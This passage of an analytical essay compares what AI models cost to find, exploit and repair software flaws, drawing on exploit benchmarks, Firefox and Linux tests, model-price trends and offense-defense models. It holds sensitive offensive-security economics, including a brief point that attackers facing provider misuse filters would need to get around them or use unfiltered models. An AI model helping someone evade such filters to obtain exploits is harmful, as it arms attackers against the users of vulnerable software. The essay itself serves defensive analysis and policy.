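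The $20,000 is also an uncertain estimate of what the next search would cost, because it rests on one serious find. If the chance per run was one in a thousand and the runs were independent, another thousand runs would miss such a flaw 37% of the time. An attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of finding one would need about 3,000 runs, or $60,000.

### Smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money, so the cost of an attack can be compared with what it would earn. The technology site Tech2Geek describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 scanned 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The scans cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. GPT-5 found two new flaws and exploited them in simulation, at an average cost of about $1,740 each, including the failed scans.

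Although a scan cost only $1.22, the two exploits would have earned $3,694, just $218 more than the campaign's total model fees. That profit excludes any other expenses.

Attacks on contracts that hold more money would pay much better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in a newer test. The exploits would have yielded about $35 million in total, but the paper doesn't give the model fees. Real attackers had already exploited these 12 contracts, so the set leaves out the thousands of contracts where a search would find nothing. An attacker's profit probably depends much more on choosing a valuable target than on the price of the model.

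### Firefox and Linux exploits

The $2,000 per exploit from Anthropic's Firefox test with Claude Opus 4.6 includes the cost of failed attempts. Only two of several hundred attempts succeeded.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had made only 112 reports to Mozilla, so some of the 181 exploits must target the same flaw. The cost of the second test isn't public, but each success would have cost as much as with Opus 4.6 only if the test had cost $362,000, about 90 times as much as the first. Mythos Preview was therefore very likely the cheaper way to get an exploit, even if each attempt cost several times more.

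Anthropic had removed Firefox's sandbox from the test for both models, so a real attacker would need at least one more flaw to get past it.

The Linux figures are for individual exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel flaws, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to exploit these succeeded. The two exploits they describe cost under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took a day or less. If the failed attempts cost as much as these two, counting them would at most about double the cost per successful exploit, to between $2,000 and $4,000. The average may well be lower, because the researchers picked the two that best showed the model's abilities.

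Both Linux exploits require an account on the machine and a permission that most well-secured machines don't give to ordinary users. Still, the prices are low compared with human labour. Expert testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Two 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour would cost $8,000.

### Failed attempts on 898 known flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of exploit prices. It tested AI agents on 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8 and the Linux kernel. Each agent received a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to gain control of the program. The standard defences and the model providers' misuse filters were off.

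The last column of the table divides the cost of all 898 attempts by the number of exploits:

| Model | Exploits | Cost of a successful attempt | Cost per exploit, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $23 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $9 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $9 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $4 | $1,435 |

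The cost per exploit includes the cost of failed attempts. GLM-5.1 had the cheapest successful attempts but the highest cost per exploit, because it succeeded in only four of 898 attempts. GPT-5.5 had the lowest cost per exploit, even though its successful attempts were the most expensive. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote half as many exploits as Opus 4.6 at a third of the cost per exploit, because its attempts often ended early with the conclusion that the flaw wasn't exploitable.

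Mythos Preview wrote the most exploits, 157, but Wang and colleagues give no cost for it. In a longer test, it was still exploiting new flaws well after the two-hour limit, so 157 understates how many exploits an attacker with more time could get.

When Wang and colleagues turned the standard defences on and repeated the successful attempts, only 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 exploits and 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 still worked. GPT-5.5's original bill works out to about $1,500 for each of those 21 exploits, nearly six times the price without defences.

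### Chrome's JavaScript engine with its defences on

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) also targeted V8, but left its defences on from the start. It gave each model 41 known flaws with their patches, and three runs at each flaw. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of them. Its runs cost $204 on average, so all 123 cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 per exploited flaw.

The cost varied a lot between flaws. On one, all three runs succeeded, at a median cost of $43. Mythos Preview failed on 23 others, and those failures account for much of the $1,400. An attacker who stopped after the first success on each flaw would have paid somewhat less.

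Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, about seven times the cost of a Mythos Preview exploit. This bounty is a better comparison than bounties for bug reports because it pays for the same kind of work. A V8 exploit gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, so the bounty isn't the price of taking over a computer.

Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the model received automatic messages to keep going or wrap up. This raised the total cost for Mythos Preview to about $36,400 and lowered the number of exploited flaws to 16, or about $2,300 each. Cheng and colleagues explain that the two versions together produced 21 exploited flaws. The combined cost was about $61,500, or $2,900 per flaw. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the 21 flaws alongside the $36,400 cost of the second version alone, which gives a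 misleading figure of about $1,700 per flaw.

Most of the other models cost less to run and produced no full exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of these, at about $3,600 for its 123 runs in the basic version. GPT-5.5 succeeded only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. Lee and Brumley record one success there, in a run that cost $17.80. Their average of $10 a run implies a total of about $1,230. The Decoder reports a total of about $3,075 and two successes. By either count, each exploit cost between $1,200 and $1,600, about the same as with Mythos Preview, which could exploit many more flaws.

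### Prices of a few dollars

Several other studies report much lower prices:

- In *FORGE* (2026), a system generated small applications containing known flaws and then attacked them. It attempted 603 flaws at an average of $1.50 and fully compromised 33 applications, which comes to about $27 per full compromise.
- *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives a price of 5 cents per valid exploit for packages of JavaScript code. One package can contain several exploitable places, so this is less than the 9 cents that the system spent on an average package.
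- Callahan, in *The $3 Exploit*, puts the price of exploiting a known flaw at $2.83 and the time at 11 minutes.

These prices may be realistic for simple flaws in small programs, but they don't apply to well-defended software. Mythos Preview's V8 exploits cost about 500 times as much as Callahan's figure. A generated application also lacks the logins, databases and neighbouring services of a real website. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), three agents tried to reproduce 80 real web flaws. They did well on simple libraries but consistently failed when the target had several components and required a login. Newer models can probably do better, but the extra work still adds to the cost.

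### The price of exploiting an unknown flaw

No published campaign separates the cost of finding new flaws in a large program from the cost of exploiting them, but the results for OpenBSD and for known flaws allow a rough estimate. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 on a search like the OpenBSD one and gets 36 findings. Three exploitation runs per finding, at Mythos Preview's average of $204 per run, would add about $22,000.

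With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 5% of the 898 flaws. If the same share of the findings is exploitable, the attacker gets about two exploits at $23,000 each. At the 44% rate for the 41 V8 flaws, the attacker gets about 16 at $2,700 each. The lower rate is probably closer for a typical search, because Lee and Brumley's V8 flaws were all serious enough to earn Google's bounty.

The estimate assumes that new flaws in one program are as hard to exploit as old flaws in others, and that an attacker has access to a model as good as Mythos Preview. An attacker could spend less by trying to exploit only the most promising flaws, as Mythos Preview did when it narrowed 100 Linux flaws to 40.

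### How a public patch lowers the bill

A patch shows which code the developers changed, so an attacker who studies it doesn't have to search the whole program. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". The model wrote its Linux exploits from little more than a flaw's catalogue number and a reference to the fix.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a patch alone helps an attacker. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max was given the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws and asked to crash the unpatched kernel. It succeeded with 56, in an average of 19 minutes and for $4.02 per flaw attempted. Including failures, each crash cost $7.18. The OpenBSD search cost hundreds of dollars per finding, though the two systems and models differ too much for an exact comparison.

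At $4.02 per attempt, trying once to reproduce each of the 629 flaws that maintainers had fixed after Anthropic's open-source scans would cost about $2,500 in total, if they were as easy to reproduce as the kernel flaws. An attacker would then still have to turn each crash into an exploit, which cost up to $1,000 and $2,000 for the two Linux flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe. Exploitation is therefore most of the cost of an N-day attack, and the patch reduces it less than it reduces the cost of reproducing the flaw.

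Descriptions of flaws help attackers too. VentureBeat cites an older test in which an AI agent could exploit only 7% of known flaws without their descriptions.

The lower cost to attackers lasts until users install the fix. Pu and colleagues note that a Linux fix often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to reach the versions people run, such as Ubuntu and Android. Attackers can move much faster, VentureBeat reports that attackers, whether or not they used AI, exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after its disclosure, although nobody had published an exploit.

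As more users update, an N-day exploit has fewer targets and is worth less. An attacker may therefore find a cheap exploit for an old flaw less attractive than an expensive one for a flaw that nobody has fixed.

### Expenses that make attacks look too cheap

Wang and colleagues gave the models a triggering input and a working copy of the program, and Lee and Brumley gave them the patch. An attacker would have to obtain these, and may not know which version of the program a target runs or how its owner has configured it. Exploits often depend on such details, and Carlini and colleagues expect that even recompiling the Linux kernel with different settings would break theirs.

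The figure of $259 per exploit also leaves out the expense of bypassing safeguards. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 under the standard instructions. An ordinary customer would therefore have to get around the filters, which takes time and accounts, or use a model without them. GLM-5.1 is free to download, but its exploits cost about $1,435 each and none of them worked with the defences on.

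Anthropic ran Mythos Preview in both May tests, and hardly anyone outside its partner organisations could use the model then, so most attackers could not have got the $1,400 price. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models of this level would be widely available within six to twelve months. Once they are, the price an attacker pays will depend partly on how well the models' safeguards work.

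A failed test run adds a few dollars to the cost of an exploit, but a failed attack can alert the target. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt, so reliability is often critical. Lee and Brumley's test partly checked for reliability by requiring an exploit to work in three rounds with different memory layouts.

To carry out an attack, the attacker must also choose victims, reach the vulnerable program, avoid detection and turn the access into money or information. The published prices exclude this work and the risk of being caught. If an attack carries a 1% chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid, that risk alone adds an expected cost of $10,000, several times the cost of a V8 exploit. A government that attacks from its own territory may face almost none of this risk.

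Leaving out human labour may matter less. Engineers at Anthropic without security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had complete ones by morning. Less skilled attackers could therefore save a lot on expertise, although they would still need to know how to use the exploits.

### Assumptions that make attacks look too expensive

Benchmark costs include every failed attempt on a fixed list of flaws, some of which may be impossible to exploit. Attackers can skip the hard flaws and use any that work, whereas Wang and colleagues counted an exploit only if it used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 gained control through other flaws in 90 more cases. Counting those lowers its cost per successful exploit from $259 to $148, though some of the other flaws may already have been public, since the programs were old versions.

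Wang and colleagues also gave each model one attempt per flaw, with general instructions and no specialised tools. A professional attacker could write better instructions, provide tools and try again. Different models succeeded on different flaws, so an attacker could use a cheap model first and an expensive one only on the flaws where the cheap one failed.

List prices may be higher than what an attacker pays. Someone with a stolen account pays nothing for the model, and a group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays only for hardware and electricity. But Lee and Brumley got their prices by connecting directly to the model companies, which allowed discounts for repeated text and halved the cost compared with going through an intermediary. An attacker who uses an intermediary to hide may lose that discount.

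An attacker saves the most by reusing an exploit. The published figures are prices per exploit, and copying one is free. If an exploit costs $1,400 in model fees and works against 100 organisations, the attacker pays $14 per organisation, while each organisation has to install the fix itself.

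## Whether repair costs fall as fast as attack costs

Repair costs are probably falling more slowly than attack costs. Model fees for a fixed level of performance have recently fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year. These fees make up nearly all of an attacker's measured costs, but most of the cost of a released fix is staff time. If model fees fell tenfold, defenders would have to cut the staff time per fix by about 90% to keep up. Even if fixes became cheaper, users would remain vulnerable until they installed them.

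### The prices side by side

The rows marked "estimate" rest on assumptions about hours, wages or success rates, while the others come from recorded spending.

| Case | Stages covered | Spending counted | Result counted | Cost per result | Year | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, top three teams | Search, proof, patch | Model fees, cloud machines | Patch that scored | $1,600 to $3,300 | 2025 | Zhang and colleagues' counts |
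| Direct prompts on 230 known flaws | Patch | Model fees | Plausible patch | $0.01 to $0.10 | 2025 | *PATCHEVAL* |
| Claude Code on 63 known flaws | Patch | Model fees | Correct patch | $3.62 | 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
| The same patches | Patch, review | Model fees, reviewers | Correct patch | $120 | 2026 | Estimate from the same test |
| Open tools on live projects | Search, proof | Mostly model fees | Reported flaw | $20 to $90 | 2026 | The tools' developers |
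| Firefox, April | Mainly repair | Staff time | Fix | $950 to $3,800 | 2026 | Estimate from Mozilla's counts |
| Anthropic's open-source scans | Triage to release | Staff time | Fix | $1,900 to $14,400 | 2026 | Estimate from Anthropic's counts |
| Known flaws, defences off | Exploit | Model fees | Exploit | $259 | 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| Known Chrome flaws, defences on | Exploit | Model fees | Exploited flaw | $1,400 | 2026 | Lee and Brumley |
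| Unknown flaws in a large program | Search, exploit | Model fees | Exploit | $2,700 to $23,000 | 2026 | Estimate from several tests |

Google has published no price for Big Sleep's findings or CodeMender's fixes.

Few of these rows are directly comparable. The two Claude Code rows describe the same patches, so the difference between them is the cost of review. The Firefox and open-source rows both count fixes and use the same wage, but the Firefox estimate leaves out the people who sorted reports, so comparing them exaggerates how much a company saves by repairing its own code. Wang and colleagues' $259 can't be compared directly with Lee and Brumley's $1,400, because most of the exploits in the $259 test stopped working once the defences were on.

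The cost-exchange ratio divides the defender's cost by the attacker's. The most comparable costs are those of a fix from the open-source scans and an exploit for an unknown flaw. Their ratio ranges from 0.08, using the lowest defender's cost and the highest attacker's cost, to 5.3, using the highest defender's cost and the lowest attacker's cost. Defenders could therefore be paying anywhere from about a twelfth as much as attackers to about five times as much. Including the defenders' search fees would raise both figures, and including the attackers' labour would lower them.

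The two rows for exploiting known flaws aren't comparable to repair costs because developers had already fixed those flaws. The remaining expense for defenders was installing the fix.

### How fast model prices are falling

A vendor can make AI cheaper by charging less for an existing model or by selling a better one at the same price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, separated these effects using 21,024 posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell only about 7% a year for the same models, but about 40% a year at equal capability, as measured by benchmark scores. The 40% estimate ranges from 29% to 59% depending on which benchmarks Zhu included and how he corrected for errors in them.

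The decline was also uneven. Half of it occurred in two months of 2025, because popular cheap models first appeared in the data then. Zhu found no clear decline from January to July 2026. Du (2026) reports similar long-run rates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

Models need different numbers of tokens for the same task, so the price per token alone doesn't determine the cost of a result. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running whole benchmarks. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. This rate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and the decline was roughly half as fast when all models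 were included. The programming test is the closest of the three to vulnerability repair, but it had only 21 price points from 19 models, so its rate is the least certain.

An older estimate from Epoch AI is much higher, with prices falling 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score. It uses prices only up to early 2025, and the fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not have lasted. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that these data don't account for models that reason at length before answering. It estimates that prices are now falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year, in line with Gundlach and colleagues.

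The table shows what something that costs $100 today would cost in a year at each rate:

| What stays the same | Period measured | Cost after a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | $93 | Zhu |
| Measured capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | $60 | Zhu |
| The market tier, per token | 2020 to 2026 | $53 to $64 | Du |
| Benchmark score, whole test | April 2024 to November 2025 | $10 to $20 | Gundlach and colleagues |
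| Benchmark score, per token | Up to early 2025 | $0.11 to $11 | Epoch AI |

Much of the gap between $60 and $10 to $20 arises because the studies tracked different prices. Zhu averaged over the whole market, including models that few buyers would choose on price, while Gundlach and colleagues followed the best deals. Attackers and defenders who shop around should see something closer to the faster price decline, but a company tied to one vendor may not.

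Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and found no clear trend. It seemed to rise or fall depending on the method, and the margins of error were too wide to tell which. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, so they couldn't show whether models had started using more or fewer tokens. Zhu withdrew the per-task result he had published in the paper's first version. The lack of a clear per-task trend doesn't refute the five- to tenfold decline, because his per-task data included only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had identified as the cheapest for their performance.

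None of these studies measured the price of repairing or exploiting a vulnerability. Applying their rates to either is an assumption.

### Why cheaper tokens need not mean cheaper fixes

The cost of a correct fix has several parts:

*cost per correct fix = (tokens per attempt × price per token + machine time + review per attempt) × attempts per correct fix + staff time for release.*

A lower token price reduces only one component of the cost, and the others can rise at the same time. Epoch AI gives an example of the opposite case, in which the token price rose but the number of tokens fell. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on a difficult mathematics test in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The total cost fell to about a third, although each token cost nearly three times as much. Anyone who tracked only token prices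 would have wrongly concluded that reaching this score had become more expensive.

Token use can also increase. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A security team that always switches to the newest model could therefore pay more per attempt each year, even as the price of matching last year's performance falls. The extra spending is worthwhile only if it produces enough additional correct patches.

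Lower token prices also don't make machine time cheaper. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, a tenfold cut in model fees would have reduced the teams' total bill by only about a fifth. Staff time limits the savings even more. With a free model, each correct patch from Claude Code would have cost $117 instead of $120.

Attackers' token use can rise too, but their success rate may rise faster. In Wang and colleagues' test, a successful attempt cost nearly twice as much with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 succeeded more than twice as often, and the cost per exploit fell by 39%. A better model can also help defenders by producing correct patches more often, but someone still has to review them.

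### The race in numbers

Suppose a released fix costs a defender $4,000, made up of $400 for machines and $3,600 for 36 hours of staff time, and a working exploit costs an attacker $5,000, almost all of it in model fees. These figures are invented, but there is a real reason for the defender to need more labour. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, while a patch is harder to check because a wrong one often passes every test.

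Now suppose all machine costs fall tenfold:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's machines | $400 | $40 |
| Defender's staff | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| **Defender's cost per released fix** | **$4,000** | **$3,640** |
| Attacker's model fees | $4,950 | $495 |
| Attacker's labour | $50 | $50 |
| **Attacker's cost per exploit** | **$5,000** | **$545** |
| **Cost-exchange ratio** | **0.8** | **6.7** |

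The attacker's cost per exploit drops by 89%, while the defender's cost per fix drops by 9%. With their budgets unchanged, the attacker could buy about nine times as many exploits and the defender 10% more fixes.

To bring the ratio back to 0.8, the defender would have to cut the cost of a fix to $436. After $40 for machines, that leaves $396 for staff, which pays for about four hours instead of 36, so automation would have to remove 89% of the staff time.

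There is a simple general rule if the attacker's costs consist entirely of model fees. When machine costs fall by a factor of *k*, the ratio stays the same only if the defender's total cost also falls by a factor of *k*. The defender's machine costs already do, so staff time has to fall by the same factor:

*share of staff time to remove = 1 − 1/k.*

To keep pace with a twofold fall in prices, defenders would have to cut the staff time per fix by half. A fivefold fall would require a cut of 80%, and a tenfold fall a cut of 90%. These cuts compound, so after two tenfold falls the 36 hours of staff time would have to shrink to about 22 minutes.

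This effect is smaller if the attacker also pays for labour. If $1,000 of the attacker's original $5,000 had paid for people, a tenfold fall in model prices would raise the ratio to 2.6 instead of 6.7, and the defender would have to remove 70% of the staff time to restore the original ratio. The published attack prices leave out most of the work of choosing victims and avoiding detection, so the 90% figure is probably too high for many real attacks. It is more accurate for an attacker who has automated that work as well.

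### How much of the work models could take over

In the estimate for Anthropic's open-source scans, checking findings made up about 70% of the human cost per fix. If models did all of this checking for free, that cost would fall about 3.3-fold, so defenders would keep pace with a price fall of the same size. Prices would fall that far in six to nine months at a rate of five- to tenfold a year, or in more than two years at the 40% a year that Zhu measured. To keep pace after that, defenders would also have to automate much of the work of writing, testing and releasing fixes.

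The price of the models is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models do tasks near the limit of their abilities for about 3% of what a person would cost. At that rate, the defender in the example would have to hand over 92% of the staff's work instead of 89%. But the models complete such tasks only half the time, so someone has to find out which results are wrong, and for patches this checking is the expensive part.

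Some triage should be easier to automate than patch review, because a model can attach a working exploit to its report. The LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 analysis of Mythos Preview's likely effects, describes this as the main way exploit-writing models help defenders, and notes that companies have begun asking for such proofs instead of long reports. An exploit doesn't show whether a patch is correct, though. A model can review a patch, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it.

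Recent models still make too many mistakes to work unsupervised at Epoch AI. In November 2026, it gave six of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. Those tasks weren't patch reviews, and a model might do better on code that it can run and test. But it would save staff time only if it were good enough for maintainers to accept its verdict without repeating the review.

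### More searching on both sides

The cost-exchange ratio treats each flaw separately, but an attacker can use any flaw that works. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine published arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Several of the strongest on each side depend on how many flaws both sides find, not on the cost of each one.

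Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, measure the balance by dividing the defender's total investment by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means that attacking is easier. They point out that the ratio can change when both sides invest more, even if neither becomes more efficient. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as effective.

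They argue that searching for software flaws works in a similar way. As both sides search more, the extra searching at first helps the attacker, who finds gaps the defender has missed, but later helps the defender, who starts to run out of gaps to close.

An invented example shows the pattern. A program has 100 serious flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker can use only what the defender missed:

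| Share each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 75% | 19 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides find more flaws, the number of usable ones rises until each side finds half of all flaws, then falls. But if the attacker needs only one, the defender gains little until it has found nearly all of them.

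*Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that AI will take defenders to the favourable end of this range. People could examine only a small part of the world's code, and fuzzing takes a lot of work to set up, but a model can read almost any codebase. The author guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods have together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined. As a rough check, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in April, and OpenAI's model later found 81 more. If those 81 were already in the code when Mythos Preview examined it, and no others remained, Mythos Preview had found 79% of the flaws. The true share is lower if more flaws remain, and could be higher if some of the 81 were in newer code.

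Even 75% wouldn't be enough in the example. If attackers could search as well as defenders, they would have 19 usable flaws, about twice as many as when each side found only 10%. The long-run prediction may still be right, but attackers could do better than before for a time along the way.

The result also depends on whether the two sides find the same flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports an older estimate by Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist, that attackers and defenders overlapped on 9% of bugs in young software and 0.8% in mature software. At such low rates, each fix is unlikely to remove a flaw that an attacker has found. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts much more overlap when both sides run the same model on the same code. If they find exactly the same flaws and the defender searches and repairs first, the attacker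 in the example has none left at any level of searching.

Attackers can avoid finding the same vulnerabilities as defenders by searching code that defenders haven't. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie point to industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. They think models are weaker on this less familiar code, but that an attacker who knows the field could make up for this. Early access to Mythos Preview went mainly to large vendors of widely used software, the defenders least likely to leave their code unsearched.

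*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. Browser developers may reach the point where more searching for vulnerabilities helps them, while at a small hospital's supplier it still helps attackers. An average cost-exchange ratio would not show this difference.

### Whether one missed flaw is enough

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument that attackers need to succeed only once. It describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that any one of several paths is enough (OR), but every step along that path has to work (AND). It concludes that attackers have a structural advantage because defenders have to account for every path.

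Defenders also benefit when an attack requires several steps, as it does with Firefox's sandbox, because blocking any one step blocks the whole path. If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw for each of three necessary steps, the chance of completing the path is 12.5%. Reducing one of those chances to 5% cuts the total to about 1.3%. So hardening a shared defence can reduce risk more than many individual fixes, and fixing a flaw on a path that is already blocked may reduce it very little. Defenders don't have this advantage where a single flaw gives an attacker complete control, as in the FreeBSD file server.

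### Old flaws and new code

The current surge in findings comes largely from flaws that built up over years, so it should eventually slow. How soon it slows depends on how fast developers can make repairs.

Suppose a program contains 900 undiscovered flaws and developers add 100 new ones each year. If they find and fix 10% of the total each year, they make 100 fixes and the stock stays at 900. A better model then lets them find and fix 75% a year:

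| Year | Flaws fixed | Flaws left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before the better model | 100 | 900 |
| 1 | 750 | 250 |
| 2 | 263 | 88 |
| 3 | 141 | 47 |
| Long run | 100 | 33 |

The developers have a very expensive first year, but eventually they make no more fixes than before, and attackers have only 33 flaws to look for instead of 900. In this case, the total cost of repair can fall even if the cost of each fix doesn't.

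But if staff can make only 150 fixes a year, however many flaws the model finds, the number of unfixed flaws falls by 50 a year, and clearing the original 900 would take 18 years. Open-source maintainers have been in a similar position since May 2026, receiving reports much faster than they fix flaws. A long queue also gives attackers time to find the same flaws with their own models.

In the long run, the number of fixes needed each year depends on how many flaws new code adds. If developers wrote code with twice as many flaws, they would eventually have to make 200 fixes a year to keep the number of unfixed flaws from growing. Repairs can also add flaws, as the proposed curl patch would have done.

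Developers can avoid much of this problem by searching for flaws before release. If they find a flaw in unreleased code, they don't have to write an advisory or persuade anyone to install an update, and attackers never get a patch to study. Anthropic and *Vulnerabilities and exploits* both expect this to make new software much safer. Developers still have to review the fix, so the saving is mainly in disclosure and installation. Searching before release also doesn't protect old versions already in use.

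### Installation lag

A single fix can protect many users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. Spread across all those devices, the fix costs almost nothing per device.

Every device also needs the update, and installing it can cost far more than the repair. Suppose a fix costs $4,000 and 10,000 organisations each spend two hours testing and installing it. At $100 an hour, installation costs $2 million, 500 times as much as the repair. Making the fix free would reduce the total cost by 0.2%, while automatic updates that cut the work to six minutes per organisation would reduce it by about 95%. Automatic updates also carry risk. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world.

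*Vulnerabilities and exploits* reports that internet-connected appliances and critical infrastructure rarely get updates, and that some older devices can't receive them. Organisations that can install updates often have backlogs of tens of thousands of unfixed vulnerability instances. About 48,000 vulnerabilities became public in 2025, so these organisations have to choose which to fix first.

The effect of faster attacks depends on how long users take to install updates. If attackers need 30 days to turn a public patch into an exploit, a company that installs updates after 60 days is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, that exposure nearly doubles to 59 days. For healthcare organizations, which take 491 days on average to install updates, it rises only from 461 to 490 days. A hospital would gain far more from installing updates sooner than from slower attacks.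 A user whose browser updates within a week would go from no exposure to as much as six days.

Writing the patch faster wouldn't shorten any of these periods, because they begin when the patch comes out. It would only shorten the time before release, when attackers might find the flaw independently. If nobody else would have found the flaw, releasing a patch can leave users who are slow to install it worse off, since attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw.

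Cheap exploits could make this a bigger problem than it has been. In 2025, about 4,000 published vulnerabilities were rated critical, but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were known to have used. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* attributes most of this gap to attackers' lack of time and predicts that AI will close it. Most of the 4,000 may instead be too hard to exploit. With the defences on, Mythos Preview exploited about 5% of Wang and colleagues' known flaws, and the same share of 4,000 would be 200, close to the number CISA added. However, the tested flaws were different ones, and the model had only two hours for each, so attackers with more time or better models could probably exploit a larger share.

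Anthropic recommends some protections that don't depend on installing any particular patch: safer default settings, logins that require more than a password, and detailed logs that help detect intrusions. These measures also make it harder to attack through flaws that nobody has reported yet. An organisation pays most of their cost once, and no price per fix includes it.
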